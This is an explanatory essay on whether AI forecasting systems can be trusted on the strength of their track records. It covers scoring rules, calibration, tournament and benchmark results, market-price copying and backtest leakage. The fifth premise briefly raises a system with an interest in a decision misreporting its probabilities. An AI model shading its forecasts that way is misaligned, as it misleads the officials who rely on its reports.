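# Trusting AI Predictions on the Strength of Their Track Record

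## What a record of forecasts measures

A forecaster's track record is the full set of probabilities the forecaster has given on questions whose outcomes are now known. Meteorologists were arguing about how to grade such records before 1900. Today language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, also have track records, on elections, economic figures and football matches. On questions that are settled within weeks or months, the best models come close to the accuracy of prediction markets, where people bet money on the same events.

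People would like to use these systems on harder questions too. For example, a health ministry might have to decide this week whether to order vaccine against a new strain of bird flu, and an AI system might put the chance of sustained spread between people within a year at 4%. The ministry can't wait a year to see what happens, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence about the forecast, because the strain could spread even if 4% was a sensible estimate. But the ministry does have the system's record on several hundred other questions. Whether that record gives it a reason to act on the 4% depends first on what such a record measures.

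Some AI safety researchers would like AI systems to do much more of their work by making predictions that people can check, instead of taking actions. An action has its effects at once, and whoever approves it must either foresee those effects or trust that the system did. A clerk can score a prediction once its date has passed, however opaque the reasoning behind it, and people still make the decisions in the meantime. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has even proposed an AI that only predicts.

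Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024, also comes from wanting something checkable, but it aims for proof, a stronger assurance than a track record can give. The scheme combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification. Where someone can produce such a proof, it is better evidence than any track record because it covers cases that nobody has tried. But the proof holds only relative to the world model, and somebody still has to test that model by comparing its predictions with outcomes. For the bird flu strain, nobody has a world model good enough to prove anything with, so the track record is the evidence available.

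### Scoring a probability

Counting how often a forecaster is right does not work as a way to grade probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, an ongoing test in which language models forecast events that people trade on the prediction market Kalshi. The paper illustrates the problem with an event whose true probability is 60%, to which Alice assigns 60% and Bob assigns 100%. If each has to name the likelier outcome, both choose the event and are right 60% of the time, although anyone who bet everything on Bob's forecast would lose it all the other 40% of the time.

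The usual remedy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, a record of certain predictions that all turn out wrong scores 1, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Alice can expect a score of 0.24 and Bob 0.40.

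Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing as a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, and his worry was that a grading scheme changes what forecasters are willing to put down. It is often easier, he remarked, to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that left nobody anything to gain by "hedging". (His own version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the modern scale.)

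Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. That is the definition in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, who trace the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Say the forecaster believes that the event has probability p, and reports r. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and she scores r². Her expected score is therefore

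p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (r − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when r = p. The remainder, p(1 − p), comes from the event's unpredictability, and no report can lower it. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. If Brier had averaged the gaps without squaring them, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better to claim certainty than to report what she believes.

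The proof assumes a forecaster who cares only about getting a good expected score, so it doesn't apply to one who also cares what the ministry does next.

The other common rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It too is strictly proper. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors about rare events. When an event happens, the Brier score for that question is 0.980 if the forecaster had put it at 1% and 0.998 if she had put it at 0.1%. The log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. This matters for questions like the ministry's. If the true chance is 1% and a system reports 0.1%, its expected Brier score worsens by less than a hundredth of its value, while its expected log score worsens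 by about a quarter.

Gneiting and Raftery's main theorem shows how to make a proper scoring rule from any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout. When a forecaster reports r, the rule uses the tangent to the curve at r. Her score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not. If her belief is p, her expected score is the tangent's height at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so she does best by reporting p. The Brier score with its sign reversed comes from the curve −p(1 − p), and the log score comes from p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The second curve becomes infinitely steep at both ends, which is why the log score's penalty for a wrong certainty is unlimited. Apart from degenerate cases, every strictly proper rule arises this way. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*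 (2025), McCarthy gave the first version of this result in 1956, and it reached its general form in 2007. Because any such curve will do, there are infinitely many proper rules, and two of them can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. The literature often calls it "resolution", which can be confused with the resolution of a question. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days in her city and forecasts 30% every day is calibrated but has no discrimination.

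The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), found that the Brier score splits exactly along these lines:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The terms are computed from groups of forecasts with the same stated probability. In each group, f is that probability and o is the share of events that happened. The base rate, b, is the share of events that happened in the whole record. Miscalibration is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, discrimination is the average of (o − b)² over all the forecasts, and uncertainty is b(1 − b).

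*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the split in two steps and credits the first to Sanders. Within a single group, the algebra from the proof of propriety applies again, with the observed share o in place of the belief p, so the group's average score is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over the groups gives miscalibration plus the average of o(1 − o), which is the variation in outcomes left within the groups. The total variation in the record, b(1 − b), is the variation within groups plus the variation between them, which is discrimination. The variation within groups therefore equals uncertainty minus discrimination, and Murphy's formula follows. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split beyond squared error to every strictly proper score.

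The uncertainty term depends on the questions alone. A forecaster cannot change it except by answering different questions.

### Ten days of rain

An example from Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, illustrates the terms. In their imaginary city, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster who knows this gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, it rains on days 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Jain and Perchet compare the truthful forecasts with a vague sequence that uses only 60% and 40%, and an extreme sequence that turns every 80% into 100% and every 20% into 0%.

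They then apply a calibration test. For each probability a forecaster used, they measure its distance from the observed frequency of rain on those days. They average these distances, weighted by how often the forecaster used each probability, and the forecaster passes if the average is at most 0.1. The truthful forecaster passes because it rained on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and on one of the five with a 20% forecast. The vague forecaster also passes, with rain on three of five days at 60% and on two of five at 40%. The extreme forecaster fails because it rained on only four of the five "certain" days and on one of the five "impossible" ones.

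Scoring the same ten days gives the following, with a forecaster who always answers 50% added for comparison.

| Forecaster | Calibration test | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% or 20%) | passes | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Vague (60% or 40%) | passes | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Extreme (100% or 0%) | fails | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | minus infinity |
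| Always 50% | passes | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The vague forecaster passes the test while knowing almost nothing more than the coin-flipper. Such forecasts are not hard to produce. Jain and Perchet show that, in the long run, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can stay calibrated while pooling high days with low ones. For instance, the forecaster can label two 80% days and one 20% day all as 60%. By a theorem they build on, even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 results, Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, somewhat resembled the vague forecaster. Its calibration error was smaller than the market's (0.060 against 0.069), but its Brier score was much worse (0.219 against 0.187), which points to weak discrimination.

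The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test but gets a better Brier score than the vague forecaster, because the extreme forecasts separate wet days from dry ones exactly as well as the truthful forecasts do. Anyone with the record could recover the truthful forecasts by reading every 100% as 80% and every 0% as 20%, but no relabelling can recover the information missing from the vague forecasts. Brier made both points in 1950. After looking at 85 rain forecasts, he concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale, and he also warned that a good match between stated and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

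Relabelling works only if the record is long enough to reveal the distortion and the distortion stays the same on the next question. Ten days of forecasts are not enough to establish either. Someone who takes the 0% at face value may also suffer serious harm, and the log score reflects this risk by ranking the extreme forecaster last.

Whether vague or extreme forecasts are better depends on the stakes. Suppose a farmer can cover the hay each day at a cost of 5 and loses 10 if rain falls on uncovered hay. Covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. Over the ten days, the extreme forecasts cost this farmer 35, the same as the truthful ones, and the vague forecasts cost 45. If covering costs only 1, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A farmer with the truthful or the vague forecasts then covers the hay every day and spends 10, while one who believes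 the extreme forecasts leaves it uncovered on day 7 and loses 15 in total. The ministry's problem is much closer to this second case, where a cheap precaution prevents a large loss and forecasts with a slightly better Brier score can still lead to worse results.

### What a score is worth without a baseline

All these forecasters faced the same ten days. When forecasters answer different questions, their raw scores depend on the questions as well as on their skill. On a set of events of which 5% happen, answering 5% every time earns a Brier score of 0.0475, so a forecaster who scores 0.05 there has done worse than that constant forecast, which requires no skill. On a set of events with even chances, a score of 0.20 is hard to achieve. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

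The uncertainty term in Murphy's formula is a natural baseline, because it equals the score of someone who always answers with the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, therefore calls a forecast useful if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration, and he constructs one that falls short. It covers six equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster reports the exact probability for the first five kinds but reports 100% for the sixth, whose true probability is 55%. Its miscalibration is 0.034 and its discrimination is 0.029, so overconfidence on a sixth of the questions is enough to give it a score of 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.21 it would get by answering 30% to everything.

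It would also be easy to miss, because when Siegert simulated a hundred such records of 250 forecasts each, the estimates of miscalibration had a standard deviation of about 0.012, more than twice the gap between the two terms.

Comparing a forecaster with the base rate is slightly unfair, because nobody knows the base rate until the record is complete. In Brier's own example, it rained on three days out of ten. On the modern scale, his forecaster scored 0.095, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. A constant 20%, used here as a figure a forecaster might have taken from past weather, would have scored 0.22. Questions about world events often have no past frequency to look up, so researchers compare forecasters with a prediction market or a panel of people.

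The choice makes a large difference to how impressive a record looks. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, Yang and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.184 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market prices. A common way to express such results is a skill score, the fraction by which a forecaster improves on the baseline. Measured against someone who answers 50% to everything, GPT-5's skill is 26%. Measured against the market it is under 2%, well inside the margin of error. (Skill scores have a flaw of their own. Gneiting and Raftery point out that they are generally not proper, although Murphy showed for the Brier version that the gain from hedging fades as independent forecasts accumulate.)

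The baseline also has to account for when a forecast was made. The same event can be uncertain a week ahead and nearly decided a few hours before it resolves, so a system that answers late will have a better raw score than an equally skilled one that answers early. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each model with the market price at the moment of the forecast, and they exclude forecasts from the last three hours before resolution.

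### From a good record to trust

Suppose the ministry's AI system has earned a low score under a proper scoring rule and has beaten a sensible baseline on the same questions at the same times. The ministry needs five further premises to treat the 4% as a probability it can act on.

1. The record reflects the system's own foresight. It would not if outcomes had leaked into the system's training data, or if the system had largely copied better forecasters. In Prophet Arena every model sees the market's latest prices before it answers, so a tie with the market is partly a tie with the model's own input.

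2. The record is large enough for the probabilities at stake. Hundreds of forecasts near 50% are little help in judging whether things that the system puts at 4% happen 4% of the time or 12%.

3. The system could not have earned the record without the skill. The vague rain forecasts already show that a calibration test on its own does not secure this, and a free choice of which questions to answer opens another way around it.

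4. The new question is of a kind on which the skill holds. Of the events in Yang and colleagues' test, 76% were about sport and 7% about politics. Nothing in the arithmetic of scoring carries a result from there to the evolution of a virus.

5. Neither the system's honesty nor the outcome changes when someone uses the forecast. In a tournament a system may have nothing to gain from shading its numbers, and the match goes ahead regardless. A ministry that orders vaccine because of a forecast may alter the very chance that it asked about, and a system with some interest in whether the order goes through has a reason to misreport.

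A low Brier score does not establish any of these five conditions. If one of them fails, the 4% estimate may still be right, but the ministry can no longer trust it on the strength of the record. It has to read the system's reasoning for itself or ask an epidemiologist.

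## How AI forecasters have scored in live tournaments and backtests

The first premise fails if outcomes have leaked to the AI system or it has copied better forecasters. Organizers of a live tournament ask only about events that have not happened yet, which rules out leaks but not copying. In a backtest, where developers run a system on questions that have already resolved, both can occur.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

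Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has put the same questions to AI systems and to a panel of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In February 2026 it launched FutureEval, where these contests are now held, and projected that AI models would overtake the Pros by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

In its Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared Pros with bots, which are programs that call one or more language models, look up news and submit probabilities. The 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered, then merged the ten best bots' forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It merged the Pros' forecasts in the same way. Ranking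 the bots on separate questions was sensible because the ten highest scorers out of 173 owe part of their rank to luck, which does not carry over to other questions.

Metaculus compares the two teams with a version of the log score. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave to it, takes the logarithm and multiplies by 100. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros put an event at 61%, the bots put it at 50% and it happens, the bots score about −20.

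The table below covers every season in which Pros took part. The scores up to Spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two teams were equally good.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
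| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

The bots made no clear progress over four consecutive tournaments, but the gap nearly closed between mid-2025 and early 2026. This happened more than a year earlier than Metaculus had projected, although its projection was for single models using a standard prompt, not a team of ten specially built bots.

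A p-value of 0.935 does not show that the teams are equal. With a gap of only 0.26 points, it implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the Pros could be five points better and still produce a result like this one. The drop in the margin since 2025 may be more informative. It fell from nearly nine points either way in Q2 2025, on 93 questions, to less than four in Spring 2026, on 99. Because the number of questions barely changed, the drop reflects smaller differences between the teams' forecasts on each question. The bots have therefore come closer to the Pros on individual questions as well as on average, without seeing what the Pros had written.

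A team of ten bots achieved the near-tie, however, and a ministry would probably consult only one. In Spring 2026 the top bot on its own scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding more bots helps only up to a point, and Wilson gives −12.08 for a team of all 274 bots in Summer 2026. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. The Pros also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots kept the average close because they often won by larger margins. The bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, the same type as the bird flu question, and 3.47 on 21 questions asking for a number. These samples are small, and Metaculus puts little weight on the split.

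A track record also belongs to a whole system, including the tools around the language model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus' review of eleven of its own analyses, reports that the five best bots of autumn 2025 beat plain versions of the models inside them by 5 to 11 points per question. These tools typically search several news sources, run the forecast a number of times and combine the answers. An ordinary chatbot given the bird flu question would not have that record, though such chatbots may soon forecast as well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialized systems by about six months.

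The Pros are no longer a purely human benchmark, because many forecasters now use language models for research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%.

### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot alone and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. At least one question was close to the ministry's own: whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had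 not been passengers on a particular ship.

The win is less impressive than the size of the field suggests, because most entrants answer few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. The Cup's scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, and a bot can revise its forecasts all night while a person with a job cannot. Constant revision is useful to a ministry that wants a forecast kept current, but a score earned that way is weaker evidence for the accuracy of a single estimate that the ministry has to act on this week.

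The human forecasters in the Cup are also not necessarily the best available. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such results to exhibition matches and did not conclude that AI forecasters are as good as skilled humans. He forecasts for a living and works with one of the AI startups, Preseen, so he had reason to claim more. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close.

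### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Cup and FutureEval compare AI systems with Metaculus' own forecasters. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's rolling test, compares them with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. The institute considers market questions in some ways the better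 test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgment about one-off events, while language models have a natural advantage at looking up a data series and working out how often it rises. In July, a system from the startup Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The institute tested whether each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters on the overall score. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equality, but that is not strong evidence for equality, because a test also fails to reject when it has too little data to tell two forecasters apart. The institute acknowledged that the margins of error overlap and described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

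The comparison has much less data on humans than on AI systems. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts, on 21 July 2024, and nobody has repeated this on ForecastBench since. They answered different questions from the AI systems of 2026, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's, question by question. It then compares the superforecasters' lead over the 2024 market with Cassi's lead over the 2026 market. This works if markets were equally hard to beat in both years. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

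Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone, with little chance to revise. The company usually has them discuss and update their forecasts, and it cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. It argued that repeating the old design in the new round would only reset the clock. A reader had complained of the opposite bias in a comment on *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update on the benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a whole group, which usually beats any one member, and it is compared with a single model.

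Both complaints are fair. A median cancels out individual mistakes even if nobody confers, but it cannot supply what people learn from each other's arguments, and nothing in ForecastBench shows how much that would have added. FutureEval gets around the frozen baseline, since it recruits Pros afresh every season, and there the gap has nearly gone. (In the same reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' finding that Pros led in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of the contests up to mid-2025, but not of Spring or Summer 2026.)

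Good Judgment also disputed that market questions require as much judgment as the institute claims. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and anyone with a sports or climate database can make a decent start on both. The company had pointed out in an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons and the dataset type. Its customers ask about emerging risks with sparse data, and the ministry's question is of that kind.

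### Telling a copy from a forecast

Good Judgment's remaining criticism bears on the first premise. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and the Forecasting Research Institute had itself reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell in exact proportion to the prices.

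On its own, a high correlation is weak evidence of copying. If a market is good and a forecaster is good, both follow the truth and so they resemble each other. What separates the two cases is whether the forecaster does any better than the price when it departs from it, and the algebra of the Brier score shows how to measure this. Suppose that the market puts an event at m, the forecaster says m + d, and the true probability is p. The market's expected score is (m − p)² + p(1 − p) and the forecaster's is (m + d − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting gives the forecaster's expected gain over the market:

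(m − p)² − (m + d − p)² = 2d(p − m) − d².

A forecaster that copies the market price has d = 0 and gains nothing over the market, however good its raw score looks. Any other forecaster gains on average only if it moves from the price in the right direction by less than twice the market's error. If the market price is 40% and the true probability is 50%, a forecast of 50% gains 0.01 on average, while a forecast of 65% loses 0.0125, even though it is correctly above the market price.

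The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated this gain for the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better.

The count of 442 is a little harsh. The organizers give entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, but they measure gain against the price on the due date, which they don't provide. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, so an entrant who submitted the older price unchanged could count as worse than the market. When Dominus allowed for this on the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries still scored no better than the older price.

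Two forecasters came close to clearly beating the market. Cassi's best entry improved on the due-date price by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median improved on it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017), before any correction. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because others had singled out both forecasters weeks before he ran his tests. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but much less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in July because it topped a long list, and the top entry among hundreds tends to look better than it is. The August analysis scored largely the same forecasts again, so naming Cassi earlier did not remove that bias.

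A forecaster can expect to gain at most (p − m)² on a question, by naming the true probability exactly. To gain 0.0173 on average, the superforecasters would therefore have needed markets that were typically wrong by at least 13 percentage points, and Cassi would have needed errors of 15 points. Markets on platforms with few traders may be that inaccurate, but it is more likely that luck contributed to both results, and the superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 questions. GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the market in Prophet Arena would need errors of between five and six points.

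The other way to detect copying is to compare a model's forecasts with and without the market price in its prompt. The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own baseline models both ways on identical questions and scores them on its Brier Index, where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dominus compared 30 pairs of these runs. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have earned 70.9, so on average the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse.

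This finding may not apply to the best systems, because the baseline models had no access to news and the leading entries search for it. Nobody has published a paired test, with and without prices, for Cassi or the other leaders, so how much their scores depend on seeing prices is unknown. One of the 30 best entries made 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the market price. It may have been given the price, but an accurate system would often land near it anyway, and developers of outside entries do not have to reveal what they put in their prompts.

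The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 market questions in their set, and one of them wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed "about right". Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench, still favors the humans. It concludes that the information leading models add to a well-traded market's price has stayed close to zero since 2024, while the superforecasters in the one available human round added at least ten times as much. That is the same July 2024 round, so the comparison mostly repeats the evidence from those 57 questions.

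Copying market prices does no harm if someone only wants a good forecast and a market covers the question, though a ministry in that position could read the price itself. A system whose accuracy came from prices would have a record showing that markets forecast well. It would have nothing to draw on if the ministry asked about sustained spread of a new flu strain and no market covered the question.

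### The Financial Times test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper tested the system on past meetings from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information out. According to Good Judgment's reply, the AI matched the market but did not beat it. Its written reasoning suggests this was because it drew on market forecasts. For the April 2026 meeting it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Shortly before the September 2025 meeting, it listed its starting points as prices on Polymarket and on CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system does not yet have the judgment to see where the market is wrong.

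This is the clearest published case of an AI system tying with a market by reading its prices. Hiding prices from the prompt is not enough, because a system that can search the web can still find them. The same problem may affect FutureEval. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts, but some of its questions closely resemble ones on betting sites, and neither the bots nor the Pros were barred from checking those sites.

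Good Judgment also concludes that superforecasters have judgment the AI lacks, but its evidence for this is slight. In September 2025 its forecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut, while the market was in the low nineties and the AI fell below 90%. The Fed did cut, but a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064 over a forecast of 92%, and it would have received a log score of minus infinity if the Fed had held. The company also says its forecasters stayed steady in 2023 when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung, and it argues that an AI tied to market trackers would have swung with prices. No AI took part, so this claim is untested. The whole test covers only about fourteen decisions, because the Fed schedules eight meetings a year.

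Developers can also trade on their forecasts to show that they beat the market, and several report profits. But they choose their own bets, and that creates other problems.

### Leakage in backtests

Live track records accumulate slowly, and each applies to one version of a system. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entry on its main leaderboard, and by then the developer may have replaced the underlying model. Backtests are appealing because a developer can test a change on last year's questions as often as necessary and get results the same day. Most of the early claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters came from backtests.

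A backtest is fair only if the system knows nothing from after the date on which it is supposedly forecasting. Telling it to ignore what it knows does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, by Metaculus' researchers, cites an experiment in which language models were told to pretend they didn't know about events in their training data, which left a 52% gap in Brier score. Developers therefore have to use questions that resolved after the model's training data end and limit its searches to documents from before the forecast date.

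Each of those safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. A model's developer may state an end date for its training data and later add newer material. A news page can keep its original date after an editor adds the outcome, so a search engine that filters by date will let it through. The choice of questions can also give away the answers, because someone writing questions in 2026 about 2025 is more likely to ask whether a minister would resign if that minister did resign.

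Phan and co-authors tested FiveThirtyNine, their 2024 forecasting bot, on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the researcher Danny Halawi tried the bot on a different set of questions in September 2024 and could not reproduce the result. Critics also suspected that the bot had seen articles published after the cutoff date, because of confusion over that date and because Google dates pages unreliably.

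Leakage aside, the bot beat the crowd only after a final adjustment called Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of each forecast by a fixed factor that the developer learns from earlier questions. A factor of 1.5, for instance, turns 70% into 78%. This adjustment is legitimate, and the same sort of relabelling would correct the extreme rain forecaster's probabilities. But the developers did not apply it to the crowd's forecasts, and without it the bot scored 0.0999 and lost to the crowd.

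The bot's lead was tiny in any case. An average advantage of 0.0018 over 177 questions adds up to about 0.32 in total squared error. A single event that happened after the bot put it at 30% and the crowd at 10% could produce all of it.

A later system, AIA Forecaster, had better safeguards, and Metaculus' researchers consider its report the most careful of those claiming parity with human forecasters. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results.

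The effect of a 1.65% leak rate depends on how many results the system reads for each question. If it read thirty and the leaks were scattered at random, about four questions in ten would include at least one. In practice leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many would reveal nothing decisive. But the lead over the superforecasters is so narrow that a few leaks could produce it. A system that would otherwise score 0.111 would score 0.108 if leaks revealed the right answer with certainty on fewer than 3% of the questions.

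The case for AIA Forecaster is stronger because its developers also tested it live, on 64 markets between 15 and 26 August 2025. Its Brier score was 0.1002, but the developers said 64 markets were too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus. In live testing, removing the system's ability to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse, so nearly all of its accuracy depended on what it found. That would have included some news and, on actively traded questions, may have included market prices.

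Models that do well in backtests have sometimes also done well in live forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of Foresight-32B, a model trained on past questions, which beat a much larger model in a backtest and then took first place in Prophet Arena's live sports ranking. Metaculus' researchers recommend backtests with strict cutoffs for developing a system, but do not accept them as proof that it has matched superforecasters. This seems right, because choosing between two versions of a bot requires only that leaked information about outcomes help both about equally, whereas a fair comparison with people who forecast before the event requires that almost nothing leak.

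The best protection against leakage is still to ask about events that have not happened, because their outcomes cannot be in any training set. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) collected win, draw and loss probabilities from four leading models before each of the tournament's 104 matches and compared them with a bookmaker's. The models had a web tool and could look up published odds, so the relevant figure is their gain over the bookmaker.

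## How many resolved forecasts it takes to trust a small probability

Even if the ministry's AI system has seen no leaked outcomes and copied no market prices, its record may be too short to support a forecast of 4%. Only its forecasts near 4% bear directly on how often events it rates at about 4% happen. If one forecast in ten falls in that range, a record of 300 contains thirty of them.

If a system is accurate, about one of thirty events it puts at 4% should happen. If such events really happen 12% of the time, three or four should. A ministry that rejects the system when four or more happen would reject an accurate system only 3% of the time, but it would accept one that understates the risk by a factor of three about half the time. With a hundred such forecasts, a ministry that rejects the system when eight or more events happen would make the first error 5% of the time and the second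 8% of the time. But a system whose 4% events happen 8% of the time would still pass 45% of the time.

### Runs without an event

When a system gives probabilities well below 1%, its record may contain no events at all, and the only evidence is the length of the quiet run. Say that each event has the same probability p and that the events are independent. The chance that none of n events happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, luck alone would produce a run of 299 non-events slightly less than 5% of the time, so a statistician who sees such a run can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. (The 95% describes how rarely the method misleads. It is not the probability that p is below 1%, which also depends on what the statistician had reason to believe beforehand.)

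| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Forecasts needed if no event happens | Forecasts needed if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 4% | 74 | 117 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

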